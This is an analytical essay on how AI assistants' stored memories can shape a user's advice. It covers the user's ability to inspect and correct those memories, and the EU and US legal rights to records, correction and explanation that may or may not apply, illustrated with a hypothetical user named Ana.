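Even with these marks, the company remembers far more of the conversations than Ana does. Dorri and Zwick (2025) describe this as an imbalance of power in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*. One side can record, keep, find and combine their shared history much better than the other, so it can choose which parts to bring up and how to interpret them. The imbalance exists even if the company never abuses it, and people who expect a system to remember everything may censor themselves.

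Two people can forgive each other and change more easily when both forget. A friend who heard Ana complain about travel in February will probably have forgotten by October, so Ana can come to like travelling without having to explain herself. Her assistant may still have the remark. In one of Dorri and Zwick's scenarios, a customer disputes a refused loan or a changed subscription, and the company quotes old conversations that the customer has no copy of.

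The paper makes a conceptual argument and offers predictions for others to test. It also lists accuracy among the advantages of an AI's memory, which is only partly right, because a stored chat may be word for word but the notes drawn from it can be wrong. The imbalance may do the most harm when the notes are wrong, because Ana has forgotten the conversation and has only the company's mistaken version of it.

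Dorri and Zwick propose, among other principles, building forgetting into systems and giving both sides equal access to the records. These two principles can conflict. If the system deletes Ana's February messages, they can't be held against her, but she also loses the evidence that she never wrote "travel stresses me". A company could reduce the conflict by keeping old messages in an archive that Ana could search and delete, but no longer using them for advice after a period she chose, unless she renewed them. If the company kept its own copy for disputes, she should be able to read it for as long as the company could.

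## Correction, complaint and legal rights

An archive of her old messages would let Ana prove that she never wrote "travel stresses me", but the proof helps only if someone has to act on it. Besides an explanation, she needs a run record that the company has kept, a control that changes the next answer, a named party who must respond, and an outside body that can overrule that party. Her attempt to correct the stale note could fail at any of these points.

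| What Ana does | What she needs from the company | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what went into the advice to wait | A run record containing the note as it read that day | Nobody can establish whether the note was there |
| Changes the note to "was tired after three trips in one month" | Links from the note to every conclusion drawn from it | The old conclusion returns from another part of the memory |
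| Objects that the assistant is too cautious about careers | A reviewer who can change its instructions | She gets a polite reply and the same advice |
| Takes a refusal to an authority | A record that an outsider can check | The authority has only the company's account |

### Keeping the record

A run record should name the model version as well as the inputs and output, because a company that has retired a model can't rerun Ana's question on it a year later. The company could avoid that problem by running the test as soon as she complains and storing the result.

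Deciding how long to keep the record is harder. Ana may find out only after waiting a year that the advice depended on a bad note, and if the company deletes its logs after 30 days, the record would be gone by then. The EU's AI Act requires *high-risk* systems, such as software that employers use to choose between candidates, to log events automatically, and companies must keep those logs for at least six months. These duties don't start until December 2027, and they don't cover an ordinary assistant.

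Six months is also short compared with the time regulators have, so the evidence could disappear long before their deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the European Commission's AI Office five years from an infringement to impose a fine.

A long log of what Ana asked about her health and her job would be dangerous if it leaked, and EU privacy law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A company could delete most records quickly and keep one longer when the user asks. It could also give Ana a copy with a digital signature, a code that lets anyone confirm that nobody has altered the file. The signature wouldn't prove that the software had logged everything.

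Ana might also delete the note herself before she complains, which could leave the reviewer without evidence. When she deletes it, she could have the option to make the system stop using the note immediately but keep a copy until the complaint is resolved.

### A correction that changes the next answer

Corrections don't always last. PAIR's users found that it lost their corrections, and deleting a saved memory in ChatGPT doesn't delete old chats that mention the same thing. The company therefore has to check that a correction worked, which it can do by asking the question again.

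Suppose after Ana corrects the wording, the assistant still recommends waiting in 16 of 20 runs, compared with 17 before the correction and 6 without the note. Either the old conclusion is also stored somewhere else, such as in a second note with the same meaning, or the model draws it again from the corrected note. Rewording the note was not enough, so Ana would have to delete it or restrict its use.

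*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should require controls of this kind. The researchers examined 22 systems that carry out tasks in several steps and identified six interface features that regulators could make compulsory. One is inspectable and editable memory, which would let users read, change, delete and add to what the system has stored, including preferences it has inferred. The paper also proposes rules to stop companies from hiding these controls deep in a settings menu.

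Some laws already regulate interfaces. Several countries require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails, and privacy laws require consent and opt-out controls. A button needs working software behind it, so requiring one can force a company to change the system. Companies already have reasons to offer editable memory, because it makes a product easier to use. But the researchers fear that a company might remove it for convenience, or because a trial showed that another design was more profitable.

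Their paper proposes rules based on existing products, but it doesn't test whether such rules would leave users better off. A company could also provide a working editing page while its background profile kept the old conclusion, so the researchers want outside evaluators to check that each required feature works as expected. An evaluator could plant a false note in a test account, correct it through the memory page and then ask a question that depends on the note.

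Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators start with the features that companies have least reason to provide. By that standard, a link from each saved memory to the message it came from would be a better candidate than a memory page, because ChatGPT already has a memory page but lacks those links.

### Someone who has to reply

Ana could correct the note and still object to the company's instruction to be cautious about work, which she can't edit on any memory page. Someone with authority over the instructions has to consider her complaint. She can't tell whether that is the developer, the operator or her employer, so the operator should accept every complaint and pass it on where necessary.

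A useful reply would tell Ana whether the note was in the input, whether removing it changed the advice, what the company has altered, and where she can go if she disagrees. A reviewer who has the run record and can rerun the question could answer all of this. But the reviewer couldn't determine whether Ana should wait a year, and an appeal on that question would only give her another opinion.

### What auditors can examine for her

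Ana doesn't have to understand the model's internals if someone independent can examine them for her. An auditor with access to run records can count how often an answer's source list leaves out something that was in the input.

Some problems appear only in the code or the training documents. A deleted note might remain in a search index, a filter might remove free courses before the model receives the results, or the developer might have rewarded the model for recommending a partner's products. The model's weights and activations are harder to use, as Karvonen and colleagues found when they tried tools for reading them.

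The auditor could publish a short finding in plain language, for example that corrections held in 97 of 100 test accounts. Ana would then know how far to trust the correction button, but not whether it had worked for her.

A company can refuse a private auditor more easily than a regulator. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendments, explains that the AI Office has exclusive authority over most assistants built by the same company or group as their underlying model. That seems to cover the best-known assistants. The Office can request information, inspect premises and impose fines. Under the amended Act, it can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the company fails to cooperate. When a national authority asks the Office to act on a system, the Office has four months to agree or explain why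 it won't.

However, the AI Office can enforce only the duties in the AI Act, and few of them apply to everyday assistants. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes one that has applied since 2 August 2026, which requires providers of chatbots and virtual assistants to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Ana's assistant could comply with this duty and still give her advice based on an outdated note.

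### Access and correction under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is more useful to her. If she lives in the EU, she has the right to a copy of the personal data the company holds about her (Article 15) and to have inaccurate data corrected (Article 16). The company normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell her that she can complain to the data protection authority, which can order a correction and impose a fine.

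These rights apply even when nobody has made a decision about Ana, so they cover both the travel note and the rating of her mood. But the company might argue that the note is accurate because it correctly records what the system inferred. Article 16 also lets people complete their data with their own statement, so Ana could at least have "I was tired after three trips in one month" added beside the note.

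A copy of her data still wouldn't show her what the assistant did with it. If the company sent her 300 notes, she would have to guess which one had affected the advice.

The GDPR gives people more information when a computer has made a decision about them. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such decisions in some cases, such as with the person's explicit consent, but the person can then usually ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about how much this required companies to disclose.

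### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of that question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was in fact good. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), she asked for information about the logic involved so that she could understand the basis of the score and correct it if necessary.

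An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by giving a woman neither meaningful information nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. An algorithm alone is neither concise nor intelligible enough as an explanation. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

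That last suggestion is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, although the Court did not require one in every case. The words "actually applied" may matter more for language models. Read literally, they exclude a plausible rationale that had nothing to do with the result, so a company could not meet the standard by asking its model for an explanation and forwarding the reply.

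Arthur Cox (2025), an Irish law firm, points out that a detailed description of every step in the process would not be enough either. It adds that a company may have to disclose data it has created about a person, such as a credit profile. Ana's mood rating is the same kind of data.

Dun & Bradstreet had withheld information, claiming that its algorithm was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court instead of simply refusing access. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The customer has no automatic right to see the secret, but a national law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

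The same procedure would also work for an assistant's standing instructions. The company could withhold the full text from users and competitors, and the authority could compare it with the explanation Ana had received.

The judgment built on a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held in that case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. An agency therefore can't avoid the rules by arguing that another company made the final choice.

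### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the *deployer* must explain clearly and meaningfully what part the AI system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, rather than the company that built it.

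The right in Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, except systems used in critical infrastructure. The list includes uses in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human made the decision with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right.

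Suppose Ana applies for the promotion, and her employer turns her down after software ranks the candidates. Article 86 is meant for cases like this and would require her employer to explain how the ranking affected the decision. If her own assistant persuades her not to apply, she also misses out on the promotion, but Article 86 doesn't entitle her to an explanation.

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) sets out how Europe's main federation of consumer groups wants the article to work. It asks the EU for guidelines that would:

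- encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request
- require a deployer that refuses to explain to give its reasons within a short, fixed time
- establish a two-step process, in which a person first asks for an explanation and can then complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 if it suggests a breach
- clarify how the article fits with the GDPR and other laws, so that people don't receive contradictory information.

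BEUC also wants the explanation to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as a lack of human oversight or the use of a system nobody had properly validated. This is probably too much to expect from the explanation alone, because few companies will volunteer evidence against themselves. It is more realistic to expect a company that refuses a request to give its reasons in writing by a deadline. Even a weak written refusal gives an authority something to examine, whereas Ana has little to show if her employer ignores her.

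### Whether Article 86 can be used yet

It is unclear whether people can rely on Article 86 now. On paper, the right has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. The July amendments delayed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, but they did not give a new date to Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Steptoe, a law firm, confirms that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates.

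A deployer could still refuse on two grounds. First, it could argue that no system in Annex III will legally be high-risk until December 2027. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Ana could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already exists, and that lawmakers could have postponed the article if they had wanted to.

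The other ground is Article 111(2), as amended, under which the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the chapter's starting date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes deployers, so on a literal reading this exempts every high-risk system now in use, and some could remain exempt long after 2027. However, the amending regulation's introduction describes the exemption mainly in terms of what providers must do to sell their systems. A court might therefore decide that individuals still have a right to an explanation from a deployer.

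Until a court or the Commission settles these points, a person can send a request under Article 86 but can't count on an answer. She may not know she has reason to send one, because the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them is also in the postponed chapter. Complaining may be difficult too, since FPF found in the summer of 2026 that several EU countries had not yet appointed the authorities they need.

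For a decision that software makes alone, the GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment are a safer basis, since both apply today.

### Recommender rules and American state laws

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to recommendations even when nobody makes a decision about the user. Online platforms must explain in their terms, in plain language, the main parameters their recommender systems use, why they matter and how users can change them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling.

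The rules suit a social media feed better than an assistant. They apply to services that distribute users' content to the public. A private conversation doesn't do that, although an assistant inside a large platform or search engine might be covered. The rules also require only a general description, so a platform could probably comply by stating that saved information influences its suggestions, without telling Ana anything about the travel note.

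In the United States, the rules vary by state. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, is unusually close to what Ana needs. When a company profiles someone as part of a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, that person can ask for the reason and review the data. Where feasible, the company must also tell them what they could have done to get a different result. If the data were wrong, they can have the data corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

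Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decision-making from January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions, including those about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Businesses will have to give notice beforehand, explain the logic on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. The state's privacy law separately lets people see and correct their personal information, including inferences about them.

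Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers that use AI in hiring or promotion decisions to tell workers. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, would have given people the reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct the data and an appeal, with human review where feasible. Lawmakers postponed it in 2025 and kept debating its scope, so the original text shows what such a law can contain but is a less reliable guide to the rights residents have.

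### Why these rights miss everyday advice

Most of the stronger rights apply only when someone else makes a decision about the person. When the assistant advises Ana to wait, she makes the decision herself. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use, so when she asks for advice at home, there may be no deployer. If her employer supplied the assistant, the employer may be a deployer, but it still hasn't made a decision about her.

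| Right | When it applies | Whether it helps with advice Ana freely follows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR access and correction | A company holds personal data about her | Yes, but she can't learn which data changed the advice |
| GDPR explanation of automated decisions | Software alone makes a decision with significant effects | Usually not |
| AI Act notice that she is dealing with AI | She interacts with an AI system | Yes, but the notice contains nothing about the advice |
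| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer uses a high-risk system in a decision about her | No |
| Digital Services Act recommender rules | An online platform recommends content | Only if the assistant is part of a platform, and only in general terms |
| Minnesota and California explanation rights | A business makes a significant decision about her | Usually not |

The SCHUFA judgment concerned a credit score that another company used to decide how to treat a person. A lawyer might try to extend it to Ana, since she may draw on the assistant's advice as strongly as a lender draws on a credit score. But a court would then have to treat her own choice as a decision made about her, and neither judgment goes that far.

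The boundary is less clear when an assistant acts without asking. If the company's software suspends her account, or alerts somebody because it rated her mood dangerously low, the company has done something to her. If the assistant turns down an interview because "decline" was the default reply, it would be hard to argue that she freely followed advice. Whether Article 22 covers such cases is unsettled and would depend partly on how serious the effects were.

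Consumer law covers another part of the gap. BEUC mentions the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits misleading and aggressive practices. If a training provider had secretly paid to have its course recommended, Ana might have a claim under that law even though she chose the course herself, but she would first have to find out about the payment.

### Whether to extend the rights

One argument for extending these rights is that Ana can lose the promotion because of an outdated note, whether her employer's software or her own assistant uses it. She is free to reject the advice, but that does little to protect her from an error she can't see.

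The GDPR allows her to correct the travel note but not to learn that it affected the advice, so she may never have a reason to correct it. BEUC argues that a right to complain is ineffective without information people can act on, and the same is true of a right to correct. Austria's Sozialministerium, the ministry responsible for consumer protection, similarly explains in a manual for businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

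The main argument against extending these rights to AI advice is that Ana can ignore her assistant, whereas the phone company's customer could not overrule the refusal. People have rights to contest a decision because the decision-maker has power over them. A friend who gives bad advice doesn't have to keep records or hear an appeal. The comparison with a friend is weaker when the adviser is a company that stores notes on millions of people and may earn money from what they choose, but it explains why lawmakers began with banks and employers.

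Extension would also have practical drawbacks. Companies would have to keep more records of intimate conversations, and human review of even a small share of complaints could be expensive enough to favour the largest firms. Some companies might stop giving personal advice. A duty to state reasons could produce more of the fluent explanations that persuade people without helping them judge the advice.

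These objections are strongest against a right to have the advice itself reviewed or to receive the model's reasons. They are weaker against a narrower right that would let Ana ask which stored information went into a particular answer, have the company rerun her question without an item, and get a lasting correction, all within a fixed time. The company would have to pay for the reruns and keep a record long enough to answer her, but it would not have to judge her career or explain its neural network.

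A right to an explanation on request still doesn't help people who have no reason to suspect a problem. BEUC proposes explaining high-risk decisions without waiting for a request, but an assistant answers far more questions than a bank decides loans, and most of them are trivial. The law could require an unprompted explanation only when stored personal information or a payment changed advice about work, money or health. The company would then need software to recognise such advice and test whether either had changed it, and the software would miss some cases.

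No version of the right would help someone who runs an openly available model on her own computer, because she would have no operator to complain to. She could still keep every record and edit every note.
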